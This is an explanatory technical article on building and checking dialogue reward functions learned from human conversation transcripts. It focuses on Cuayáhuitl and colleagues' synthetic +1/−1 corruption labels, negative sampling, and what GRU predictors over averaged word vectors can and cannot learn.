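# Learning a reward function for dialogue from human-human transcripts: how it is built, how it is checked and when it can be trusted

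## What a dialogue reward is and why it is hard to write by hand

A dialogue reward is a number that measures how well a conversation, or a single reply within it, went. Developers need one to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring larger numbers. The rules of board games and video games supply this number. A chat between two people about their jobs and hobbies produces no score, so a developer has to write a scoring rule, pay people for scores, or derive scores from existing transcripts. Transcripts of people talking to each other are attractive because nobody has to label them by hand, but it is hard to know whether the resulting scores have much to do with quality.

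### One short chat as a reinforcement-learning problem

Persona-Chat is a public dataset of nearly 19,000 conversations between people. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reproduces one of them. The first speaker asks what the second is doing. The second says they have just finished work, are tired and have two jobs. The first says they have just watched a horror film. The second says they would rather read, and have read about 20 books this year.

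If a chatbot takes the second speaker's place when the horror film comes up, the *state* is the conversation so far, which covers the greeting, the two jobs and the film. The *action* is the chatbot's next reply. The chatbot could ask which film, turn to books as the human did, or produce a stock phrase. The *policy* is its rule for choosing a reply in a given state, and often assigns a probability to each possible reply. After replying, the chatbot receives a reward. The partner then answers, and the conversation, now two lines longer, becomes the next state. One whole conversation is an *episode*.

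The agent tries to maximize the cumulative reward over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much later rewards count. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) illustrate why the sum matters with a user who wants to talk about politics. A political joke may please the user for one turn and then disappoint, because the system cannot debate. A short news item pleases less at first but invites factual questions, which the system handles better. Suppose the joke gets a reward of 5 and the next two turns get 1 each, while the news item gets 3 and the next two turns get 4 each. With γ = 0.9, the total is 6.71 for the joke and 9.84 for the news item. With γ = 0.1, the joke has the higher total, 5.11 against 3.44.

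Some training methods estimate the cumulative reward that would follow each candidate reply and pick the reply with the highest estimate. Others directly raise the policy's probability of giving replies that led to high reward. In both cases the reward alone determines what counts as improvement, so an error in the reward directly affects the agent's behaviour.

### Task dialogue has a score, of a kind

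In some conversations, a developer can check whether the purpose was achieved. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge. Their reward for a dialogue was 20 × 1(success) − N, where 1(success) equals 1 if the dialogue succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of turns. A six-turn dialogue therefore earns 14 if it succeeds and −6 if it fails. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, report that most work on task dialogue uses a hand-designed rule of this form. They add that the signal is sparse because the large reward comes only at the end, which slows learning.

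The designer also has to choose the constants. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tunes the balance between the 20 for success and the −1 per turn for each domain, based on how success rate and dialogue length change with the weights.

It is hard to decide whether a dialogue succeeded. In an example from Su and colleagues, a paid test user is told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user asks for the phone number, forgets the address, and hangs up satisfied. The dialogue failed according to the instructions, but the user rated it a success. Real callers have no such instructions to check against, and the system doesn't know in advance what they want. Asking them whether the dialogue succeeded is also unreliable, because people answer carelessly or decline to answer. When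 Su and colleagues kept only dialogues where the user's rating matched the check against the instructions, they needed about 700 dialogues to get 500 usable ones. They then used a model to estimate success and requested the user's rating only when the estimate was uncertain, which happened 454 times over 2,550 training dialogues.

Chat for its own sake lacks even this disputed notion of success. The user has no address to obtain, and a short conversation is not better than a long one. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) states that in open-ended tasks generally, success is ambiguous and has several dimensions, and that there are many valid answers, each of which may satisfy only part of the request.

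### Rules, ratings and transcripts

The best-known hand-written reward for chat comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). To stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything, the paper expresses three properties of a good reply as formulas. The formulas use an existing language model that gives the probability p of one utterance following another.

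*Ease of answering* penalises replies that invite a dull response. The researchers listed eight dull responses by hand, and for a candidate reply a they computed

r₁ = −(1/8) Σ (1/nₛ) log p(s | a),

summing over the eight responses s, each nₛ words long. If a four-word dull response has probability 0.01 after the candidate, its term is about 1.15; if the probability drops to 0.0001, the term rises to 2.30. *Information flow* discourages an agent from repeating itself. It is r₂ = −log cos(h, h′), where h and h′ are the numerical representations of two consecutive turns by the same speaker. Identical turns have a cosine of 1 and earn 0, and less similar turns earn more. *Semantic coherence* keeps the reply on topic. It adds the log-probability of the reply given the previous two turns to the log-probability of recovering the preceding turn from the reply, each divided by the length of the text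 it predicts. The reward is the weighted sum

r = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

The researchers then trained the chatbot to increase this sum in conversations of up to five turns between two copies of itself. On 200 simulated conversations, human judges preferred the new model 72% of the time and the model that training had started from 12% of the time. For single replies the preference was slight, at 40% to 36%. Simulated conversations also lasted longer, averaging 4.48 turns against 3.40, but this result is partly circular because the researchers ended a conversation when a dull response appeared, and the reward penalises replies that provoke dull responses.

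The rules helped, but they did not prevent all repetition. Two agents could ask each other's age and name in an endless cycle, because r₂ compares only consecutive turns and misses a loop that repeats every two turns. Li and colleagues conceded that a manual reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and wrote that the system should ideally receive rewards from people.

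*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) used the same three measures in a system for choosing between ready-made replies, combining them with measures of sentiment and topic under hand-set weights. Given one reply that a user had praised and one drawn at random, this ranker put the praised reply first 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A neural network trained on user ratings did so 84.7% of the time. Because the hand-made ranker mixed several measures, its poor result can't be attributed to Li's formulas in particular, but it shows that a sensible-looking list of qualities can be of little use once someone has to turn it into a numerical score.

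Hand-written criteria have since returned in a more flexible form, the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a program can check answers in mathematics and coding against known solutions, while for open-ended tasks developers now write explicit criteria, have a language model judge each one, and combine the verdicts into a single reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that mines separate rubrics from web resources for each case. Rubrics remove the need for formulas like r₁, but they make the reward depend strongly on the judge.

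Paying people for scores is the most direct alternative. Serban and colleagues did this for their entry in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for university teams building chatbots for its voice devices. In their system, 22 programs proposed replies and a policy picked one. Crowd workers saw the end of a conversation and four candidate replies, and scored each reply from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (excellent). The team collected 199,678 scores.

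*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), the team's longer account, reports that workers overrated generic replies, which do little harm once but ruin a conversation when repeated. The researchers therefore lowered many scores by hand, for example changing every 5 to a 4 for four of the programs. A neural network with 1,458 input features learned to predict the adjusted labels. On held-out examples, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.40 with those labels, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. When the policy followed these predictions, about 46% of the replies it chose were still labelled "poor" or "very poor".

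Crowd workers' ratings of single replies were also not a reliable guide to what live users would think of a whole conversation. The team trained a second model to predict user scores, using 4,340 conversations that users had scored at the end. Its rank correlation with real scores was 0.19, and its squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always guessing the average. Many users gave no score, and the researchers suspected that these were the disappointed ones. In the first live trial, with about 200 scores per policy, the policy that learned from crowd labels averaged 2.80 out of 5. Adjusting it towards the predicted user score gave 2.74, and a simple rule that took its replies from two stock chatbots got 2.86. Each figure had a margin of error of about 0.2, so neither learned reward showed a clear improvement over the rule. Another policy, trained in simulation with rewards computed from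 the crowd-label model, scored 3.15, but in the next trial it scored 2.92 and came behind a policy that had learned directly from user scores.

Collecting ratings takes money and time, and the ratings are still sparse and noisy. Shalyminov and colleagues report that users rated fewer than half of the conversations in their own Alexa Prize data. Each rating was a single score for the whole conversation, and some plainly bad conversations got good scores.

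This makes it tempting to use transcripts alone. The idea is older than neural chatbots. Su and colleagues trace it to a 2008 paper by Paek and Pieraccini, who inferred a reward from human-human dialogues so that a system would imitate them. In 2018, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues proposed a version that gives +1 to the reply a person actually gave and −1 to a reply chosen at random from another conversation and put in its place. Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues then trained chatbots with this reward in *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019). Other researchers train a classifier to tell human replies from machine replies and use its score as the reward.

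Shalyminov and colleagues used another signal from transcripts, the length of conversations between people and their chatbot, as a proxy for quality. With enough data, their ranker trained on length ranked the praised reply higher 87% of the time and outperformed the one trained on ratings. They justified using length by its correlation of 0.67 with the number of turns containing praise. But longer conversations have more turns in which praise can occur, and length also correlated with the number of turns containing complaints, at 0.49.

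Conversation length illustrates the trade-off in every reward taken from transcripts. The labels cost almost nothing and cover every conversation on file, but the reward measures something other than quality, such as how long people stayed or how closely a reply resembles what a person said.

### Three meanings of "true reward"

A reward predictor is a trained model that estimates a conversation's reward. Researchers test it by comparing its estimates with the "true" reward, which can mean three different things.

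The true reward can mean the *synthetic label*, a value that a rule computes from how a training example was made, with no human judgement. Under the +1/−1 rule, an eight-turn conversation with all its real replies has a true reward of 8, and the same conversation with every reply replaced has −8. It can also mean the ratings people give, which depend on who the raters are and what they rate. A crowd worker who sees four candidate replies is judging something different from an Alexa user who has had the whole conversation. Finally, it can mean the quality one actually wants, which no dataset records. Leike, Krueger and colleagues observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that real tasks do not come with a reward function and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions.

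The horror-film chat shows how the three can differ. The second speaker's remark about preferring books earns +1 because a person wrote it. A rater might mark it down for dismissing what the first speaker had just said. Whether it made the conversation worse depends on what the speakers wanted from it, and they did go on talking about films.

In papers on learning rewards from transcripts, "reward" often refers to a synthetic label. For example, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues reported in 2018 how well predictions matched "true dialogue rewards", which were sums of the +1 and −1 values their own procedure assigned.

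Their measure, like that of many others, is the Pearson correlation. For each conversation, the calculation multiplies the difference between the true value and the average true value by the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It then adds up these products and divides the total by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The correlation is 1 when the predictions, plotted against the true values, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one.

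Suppose four conversations have synthetic labels of 8, 4, −4 and −8, and a predictor outputs 2, 1, −1 and −2. The correlation is exactly 1, even though each prediction is only a quarter of its label, because correlation ignores scale. Now suppose people rate the same conversations 3, 4, 3 and 2 out of 5. If these ratings are used as the true scores instead, the correlation for the same predictions is 0.67.

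In the 2018 study, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues call their predictor's correlation strong, and higher than the 0.40 that Serban's team had reported. But the 0.40 measures agreement with scores from paid human raters, while theirs measures agreement with labels that a program generated. A predictor could agree very well with the program's labels and still correlate below 0.40 with the human scores.

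## Making labels by corrupting real conversations

In the 2018 study by Cuayáhuitl and colleagues, a short program generates synthetic labels by making several versions of each real conversation, each with a different number of random replies.

The real conversations come from Persona-Chat. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote them while playing characters from a set of 1,155 personas, each described in five sentences (Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues, 2022, *DEAM*). The personas are probably why the tired second speaker in the horror-film chat turns out to be a stunt double. They also mean that some replies are meant more to mention a fact about the character than to answer the other person.

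The training set has 17,877 conversations, which average 7.35 turns each, and the test set has 999. A turn is a line from speaker A and a reply from speaker B.

### The generator, step by step

For a conversation of T turns, the program makes T + 1 versions, one for each number n from 0 to T:

1. It sets the label to T − 2n.
2. It copies all of A's lines unchanged.
3. In the first n turns, it puts a random line from another conversation in place of B's reply. In the remaining turns, it keeps what B really said.
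4. It stores the resulting conversation with its label.

Each of the T − n real replies contributes +1 and each of the n random ones contributes −1, so the total is (T − n) − n = T − 2n.

The horror-film chat has eight turns, so it yields nine versions, labelled 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, −6 and −8. With the replacement lines that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues print, B answers A's greeting in the version labelled 6 with a remark about a singer who used to perform country music, and everything after that is real. In the version labelled 4, B also responds to the horror film with "i am good how about you". In the version labelled 0, B also complains about driving a Honda Civic and asks whether A likes dogs, and only the last four replies are real. The version labelled −8 has no real replies.

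Since each conversation yields one more version than it has turns, the number of examples should equal the number of turns plus the number of conversations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots Using Clustered Actions and Human-Likeness Rewards* (Cuayáhuitl, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports 131,431 training turns. Adding 17,877 conversations gives 149,308, exactly the number of training examples in the 2018 study. For the test set, 7,793 turns and 999 conversations should give 8,792 examples, but the 2018 study reports 8,704.

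The examples are far from independent. Versions of the same conversation overlap, and the training conversations also seem to overlap with each other. In their paper on ensembles, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues count 262,862 lines in the training set, but only 124,469 (47%) are distinct, compared with 97% in the test set. The most likely explanation is that the training file contains each conversation twice, once with each speaker in B's place. If so, the 149,308 examples come from about 9,000 conversations.

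### What the rule builds into the labels

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which of eight replies to replace, but the program uses only nine because it always starts at the first turn and leaves no gaps. The first reply is random in eight of the nine versions, and the last reply is random in only one. A conversation with a real first reply is therefore always labelled 8, and one with a random last reply is always labelled −8. To predict the labels in between, a reward predictor only has to find where the random replies stop. It could do this in at most four checks by testing the middle reply, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on.

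The training data also contain no conversation that starts well and goes wrong later, although a chatbot can easily produce one. Choosing the n turns at random would fix this without changing the label formula.

The label depends on a conversation's length as well as its quality. An intact conversation of T turns gets a label of T, so a flawless four-turn chat gets 4, the same as an eight-turn chat in which two of B's replies are random. If a fraction p of the replies is random, the label is T(1 − 2p). Among conversations with the same p, longer ones therefore score higher if p is below one half and lower if it is above. This is unjustified, since two people who say goodbye after five good turns have not had a worse conversation than two who continue for eight. Dividing the label by T would remove the effect.

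Because the program doesn't change A's lines, A keeps responding to replies that are no longer there. In the fully corrupted version, B says the system needs more educators, and A answers "i bet she appreciates that very much". "She" is B's mother, whom B mentioned only in the original. A predictor can therefore detect a random reply from the line after it as well as from the line before. The line after would be a weaker clue in a live conversation, where a partner who got an odd reply would probably react to it.

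Labelling replies this way can give them the wrong sign. In another corrupted version of the same chat, from the 2019 paper on clustered actions, B responds to the horror-film line with "do you have any hobbies?" This reply gets −1, although a person could well have said it. Later in the real conversation, B says "but a good movie is always good", which adds almost nothing and gets +1. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues mention using values between −1 and +1 as possible future work.

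A random reply can fit a conversation by chance. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues drew random replies for conversations in DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday English dialogues. People checked 500 of these replies and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant. If the other 5% fit, and errors are independent, a fully corrupted eight-turn conversation has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of containing at least one replacement that fits. Each such reply makes the label 2 points too low. The rate may be higher in Persona-Chat, because Sai and colleagues avoided short, generic replies when sampling and the 2018 algorithm does not.

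Dull real replies are easier to deal with, because some can be filtered out by length. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) removed training examples whose replies were shorter than five words, which significantly improved the replies their chatbot generated. This filter removes "I don't know" but leaves long platitudes in the data.

### Other ways to make a bad reply

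Researchers have made negative examples (bad replies) in several other ways. The table shows what each kind might look like after A's line about having just watched a horror film. The first two replies come from Persona-Chat, and the other three were invented as illustrations.

| Kind of negative | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Random reply | "i am good how about you" | Usually the topic |
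| Utterance that follows the true reply | "wow! i do love a good horror movie" | Its place in the conversation |
| Machine-written reply | "I'm not sure what you mean." | Habits of the program that wrote it |
| Real reply with an edit | "I'd rather read, but I never read books." | A contradiction |
| Reply that shares words with the context | "I got the horror of my life when I saw the bill." | Only the meaning |

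Random replies are the most common choice. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, used them to train a model that scores how well a reply r fits the preceding utterance q. For each real pair they drew a random reply r⁻ and minimised

J = max{0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻)},

where s is the model's score and Δ is a margin. If Δ is 0.5 and the model gives the real reply 0.8 and the random one 0.6, the loss is 0.3. Once the random reply's score falls to 0.3 or below, the loss is 0. The model only has to rank the real reply above the random one by a sufficient margin, so the length and position effects of the T − 2n rule do not arise. A random reply that fits still misleads it.

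Tao and colleagues trained this model on about 1.4 million exchanges from a Chinese online forum and compared its scores with ratings by nine volunteers. The Pearson correlation was 0.43 for replies from a retrieval system and 0.41 for replies from a neural generator. The volunteers' ratings correlated with each other at an average of 0.49 and 0.47, respectively. Training on random negatives therefore produced scores that partly agreed with human judgment, at least for the chatbots of 2017.

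*RUBER* treats all wrong replies as equally wrong. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes a later method, SSREM, that uses information about the speakers to find four negatives that vary in how similar they are to the real reply. The model has to score the real reply above all four.

The utterance that follows the true reply is a harder negative, since it is fluent and on topic but comes one turn too late. Li and colleagues tested a classifier on such utterances and stated that a perfect one should reject them all. That standard is too strict. In the horror-film chat, the utterance after B's real reply is A's own "wow! i do love a good horror movie", which is arguably a better response to someone who has just watched one than what B said.

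Li and colleagues instead trained their classifier with their own chatbot's replies as negatives. These replies contain the errors that the chatbot actually makes, which random human lines cannot. They also contain the chatbot's verbal habits, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the chatbot's style without judging the reply. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) combine machine-written final replies with conversations whose contexts they shuffled.

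### What a model learns from easy negatives

A random reply is usually about a different subject from the conversation. A model can therefore reject most random replies by comparing topics, and training on them may teach it little else. To test this, Sai and colleagues asked annotators to write irrelevant replies that contain words from the conversation or related words. For example, when one speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", an annotator's irrelevant reply offers the other speaker a piece of cake before the gym. The resulting dataset, DailyDialog++, has five of these irrelevant replies and five good ones for each of 11,429 contexts.

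The researchers first trained their best model, DEB, on 727 million Reddit exchanges, then on the good replies and random negatives from their own dataset. The following table gives the accuracy of this model and two other versions trained on different negatives. Accuracy is measured on equal numbers of good and bad replies, so guessing would get 50%.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy, good vs random | Accuracy, good vs word-sharing |
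|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| Word-sharing | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

After training on random negatives, DEB recognised only 45.6% of the word-sharing replies as bad, compared with the 66.8% overall, and accepted the rest.

Sai and colleagues also damaged good replies to test whether models would reject them. DEB accepted 87.9% of the intact replies, 69.3% of those with jumbled word order and 60.1% of those reduced to their nouns. The model from *RUBER* accepted 77.5% of intact replies and 72.3% of jumbled ones. One would expect these results from topic matching. Random negatives are grammatical sentences written by people, so nothing in the training penalises bad grammar.

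Training on hard negatives can also teach a model shortcuts. A larger version of the *RUBER* model, when trained only on word-sharing negatives, fell from 82.4% to 64.0% accuracy on random ones. It may have learned to give low scores to replies that repeat words from the context. Length is another possible shortcut, since the word-sharing replies average 13.8 words and the good ones 10.1. This may partly explain why adding only 1% of the hard negatives to DEB's training raised its detection rate from 45.6% to 70.9%.

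Ghazarian and colleagues also object to random replacements, because advanced chatbots take the conversation into account and rarely say anything completely off topic. They instead built negative examples with four faults that these chatbots do show. Their program converts a conversation into graphs of its meaning, edits the graphs, and turns them back into text. The edits contradict something said earlier, switch pronouns or the nouns they refer to, swap in items from elsewhere in the same conversation, or delete questions and details so that a speaker seems less engaged.

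They trained the same classifier on the same real conversations, from Persona-Chat and a similar dataset, changing only how the conversations were corrupted. They then compared its scores with human ratings of coherence. On 125 conversations, the rank correlation was 0.47 with their edits and 0.29 to 0.32 with three older methods based on shuffling and random replacement. On a larger set of 2,200, the advantage was small and all the correlations were weak, at 0.19 with their edits and 0.14 to 0.15 with the older methods. Classifiers trained with the older methods did no better than guessing on the edited conversations, while the classifier trained on edits could also detect the older kinds of corruption.

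Converting text to a graph and back loses some grammatical information, such as verb tense. Only the negatives are converted, so the classifier could learn to recognize them by these losses. Its better agreement with human ratings suggests that it learned more than that.

### Negatives written by language models

Paying annotators to write hard negatives gives up the main advantage of synthetic labels, so researchers began to automate the writing. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) proposes two methods. One masks parts of a text and has a model fill them in, and the other generates a reply around given keywords. Both are meant to produce replies that resemble the context in content, contain an error that makes them inappropriate, and would fool current models.

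Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, used GPT-4 to write good and bad replies for Persona-Chat. They prompted it with the instructions that Sai and colleagues gave to annotators and requested, for each context, five good replies and five bad ones that share words with the context. A language model checks the output, and the program tries again until it passes. In one example, a speaker who has just finished an art project is asked whether they are an artist, and the bad reply is about finishing a new book. Generating replies for Persona-Chat and a second dataset accounted for most of the project's cost, about $1,000. Human annotators judged over 98% of 1,200 sampled replies "appropriate for their contexts", but it is unclear what this means for replies meant to be inappropriate.

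Some models can now reject most word-sharing negatives. GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of those in DailyDialog++, while DEB rejected 45.6% after training on random negatives. But GPT-4 accepted only 80.4% of the good replies. A small model that Zhao and colleagues trained on hard negatives accepted 91.8% of the good replies and rejected 90.3% of the bad ones. Rejecting good replies is a serious fault in a reward function because it pushes a chatbot towards a narrow range of safe answers.

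Other recent work targets specific faults. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) derives five kinds of faulty turn, including incoherent replies, non-fluent replies and misunderstandings of the user, from 200 logs of people talking to task-oriented chatbots, with crowd workers' scores and comments. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds a test for reward models that judge AI agents that use software tools. Some of its negative examples are made by taking high-scoring transcripts and adding one intended fault at a time through small edits, such as an out-of-date constraint. The edits leave the recorded tool calls unchanged and preserve the style, so a reward model cannot reject the result for being wordy or badly formatted.

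If people wrote the good replies and a language model wrote the bad ones, the reward function can again learn to tell them apart by authorship rather than quality. Zhao and colleagues avoid this for Persona-Chat by having GPT-4 write both kinds. But the good examples then show what GPT-4 writes when asked for a suitable reply, and the transcripts supply only the contexts.

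## The reward predictor and how much of the conversation it needs

In 2018, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained reward predictors to estimate the label T − 2n from conversation histories of different lengths. They concluded that chatbots need long histories, but much of that result follows from how they made the labels.

### From words to one number

The predictor starts from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers computed from large amounts of text, such that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues took a published set called GloVe, which has 300 numbers per word, and kept the first 100. Each line of the conversation becomes the average of its word vectors,

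x = (1/N) Σ v,

where the sum runs over the vectors v of the line's N words. With two numbers per word instead of 100, if "good" were (0.6, 0.2) and "movie" were (0.2, 0.8), the line "good movie" would be (0.4, 0.5). Cutting the vectors to 100 numbers probably cost little. When Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained chatbots with both sizes in 2019, they found no significant difference on unseen conversations.

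A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then reads the lines in order. This is a neural network that keeps a running summary h of what it has read, in this case a list of 256 numbers. For each new line xₜ it computes

rₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁)

zₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + U₃(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁))

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ cₜ.

The W's and U's are tables of weights that training adjusts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list cₜ is a proposed new summary. The reset gate rₜ sets how much of the old summary goes into the proposal, and the update gate zₜ sets how far the proposal replaces the old summary. If an entry of the old summary is 0.8, the proposed value is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.25, the new entry is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. Training can therefore produce an entry that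 shifts whenever a reply does not fit what came before, which is roughly what counting random replies requires. (These equations follow the 2019 paper on ensembles by Cuayáhuitl and colleagues. The 2018 paper has rₜ₋₁ in the formula for the proposal, probably a misprint.)

A second GRU layer reads the first layer's summaries, and the predicted reward is a weighted sum of its final summary. Two layers of this size have 668,160 weights, which matches the 668,000 parameters reported in the 2018 paper, so training must have left the word vectors unchanged. The same weights process every line, so a network that reads 50 lines is no bigger than one that reads a single line, and size cannot explain any difference between them.

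Training minimises the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and label. Predictions of 5 and −2 for conversations labelled 8 and −4 are off by 3 and 2, so the error is 2.5. If the input contains no information about the label, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the median label. The labelling rule spreads labels evenly around 0 for conversations of any length, so a network trained on such input learns to output about 0 every time.

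### The history experiment

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained ten networks for each history length of 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 "sentences", their term for a speaker's whole line. They measured the Pearson correlation between predictions and synthetic labels on the test conversations. The average correlation was weak with 1 or 3 lines, moderate with 5, strong from 10 upwards and highest with 25. They concluded from this that open-ended chatbots should use long, or at least very informative, histories.

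The label counts random replies over the whole conversation. The average test conversation has about 16 lines, eight of them B's. A network that reads only three lines gets one or two of those eight replies and cannot count the random ones among the rest. The paper does not discuss this explanation, which is an inference from its labelling algorithm.

The size of the effect can be calculated for an eight-turn conversation and a perfect network that recognises every random reply in its window. If the window contains only B's first reply, the network can separate the intact version, labelled 8, from the other eight versions, whose labels average −1. Its best predictions are then 8 for the intact version and −1 for the others, which give a correlation of 0.55. The paper does not state whether a short window covers the start or the end of a conversation, so the table gives the limit for both.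 The correlations found are those of the best network for each length, which the researchers chose by its performance on separate validation data. The limits are calculated from the labelling rule and do not appear in the paper.

| Lines read | Correlation found | Limit if the window is at the start | Limit if the window is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
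| 5 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |

Given only one line, the predictor cannot reach even the 0.55 in practice. A speaks the opening line, which is identical in all nine versions and so cannot help tell them apart. B speaks the closing line, but without the line before it, little distinguishes the real remark from a random human one.

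So short windows would have done badly even if no reply in Persona-Chat depended on anything further back than the previous line. A network that could judge perfectly whether a reply fits the lines just before and after it would need to see only three lines at a time. If it went through the whole conversation this way, adding 1 for each real reply and subtracting 1 for each random one, it would reproduce every label exactly. The labels therefore require a predictor to cover the whole conversation, but not to remember earlier lines when it judges later replies.

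Cuayáhuitl and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work that used only two turns or two sentences, including systems from Li's and Serban's teams. Those systems mostly had to score one reply at a time, and that reply was always in the window. Their histories may have been too short, but the experiment doesn't test that.

However, the limits explain only part of the improvement with longer windows. The best network reached about half of the possible correlation with three lines, three quarters with ten lines, and four fifths with 25. Longer windows therefore seem to have helped the networks both recognise random replies and count them. This may be because several off-topic replies in a row are easier to detect than one, or because a longer history gives the networks more to compare each reply with. The second explanation would partly support the paper's conclusion. One could test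 the two explanations by labelling only the last reply, keeping it in the window, and varying how many lines come before it.

The slight advantage of 25 lines over 50 is weak evidence about how much of a conversation the predictor needs. An average conversation fits within 25 lines with room to spare, so the extra 25 positions are mostly empty. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues filled such positions with zeros in one of their 2019 papers. If they did the same in 2018, the 50-line network had more blank input to process and hardly any more text.

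### What an average of word vectors loses

Averaging discards the order of the words in a line. "I like dogs but not cats" and "I like cats but not dogs" become the same 100 numbers, so the predictor must give the same reward to two conversations that differ only in this. Shuffling the words within every line of a conversation would not change its reward either. The GRU preserves the order of the lines but cannot recover the order of the words inside them.

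Negation changes the average only slightly. Lines in the Persona-Chat training set have a mean length of about 11 words, so adding "not" to a line of that length makes it a twelfth of the average. The average also doesn't show which word "not" negates. Contradictions are hard to detect for the same reason. "I'd rather read, but I never read books" has much the same vocabulary as a sincere remark about reading.

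Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, measured these losses by training classifiers to recover facts about a sentence from its vector. They compared averaged word vectors with networks that read the words in order. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| What the classifier had to tell | Chance | Averaged word vectors | Best trained network | People |
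|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 50 | 50.8 | 83.6 | 98 |
| Whether a noun or verb was replaced by another | 50 | 54.2 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Whether two clauses were in reverse order | 50 | 54.8 | 76.2 | 85 |

Yet a classifier given the same averages could tell with 91.6% accuracy which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. That is enough to reject most random replies by topic, which probably explains how such a crude encoding reached a correlation of 0.81.

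Another argument for averaging is that most language tasks do not depend on word order and that order-sensitive constructions such as double negatives are uncommon, as *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) points out. This argument is reasonable for text written by people, but a reward function also has to score text from a chatbot, which may make mistakes that people rarely make.

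### What replaced it

The solution was to give each word a vector that depends on the words around it. ELMo, a language model from 2018, was an early example. In *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018), it beat every other method tested by a large margin at detecting swapped words. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also compute each word's vector from its context.

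Averaging does much less damage with such representations, because each vector already carries information about its neighbours. Averaging is still used. *SDiaReward* (2026) describes a reward model for spoken dialogue with 7 billion parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the GRU predictor. Its developers compared averaging over the whole conversation with using only the representation at the last position. They preferred averaging, arguing that the last position is too sensitive to local noise.

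The training signal has changed as well. *WildReward* (2026) replaces synthetic corruption with feedback extracted from real conversations between users and chatbots, and trains a model on 186,000 examples to predict ordered grades of satisfaction. *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) uses a language model to compare replies instead of giving each an absolute score. The model receives the conversation so far with two possible next replies, one from the chatbot and one for reference, and judges which is better and by how much. A program converts this judgment into a reward. Both replies follow the same history, so the length of the conversation cannot favour either one, unlike under the T − 2n rule.

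### How much context a judge needs

How much of the history people need to rate a conversation depends on what they are asked. *Context Does Matter* (2024) varied how much of a task-oriented dialogue crowd workers could read before labelling a reply. They agreed more about whether the reply was relevant when they had the whole dialogue, but their agreement about whether it was useful was high with only part of the dialogue.

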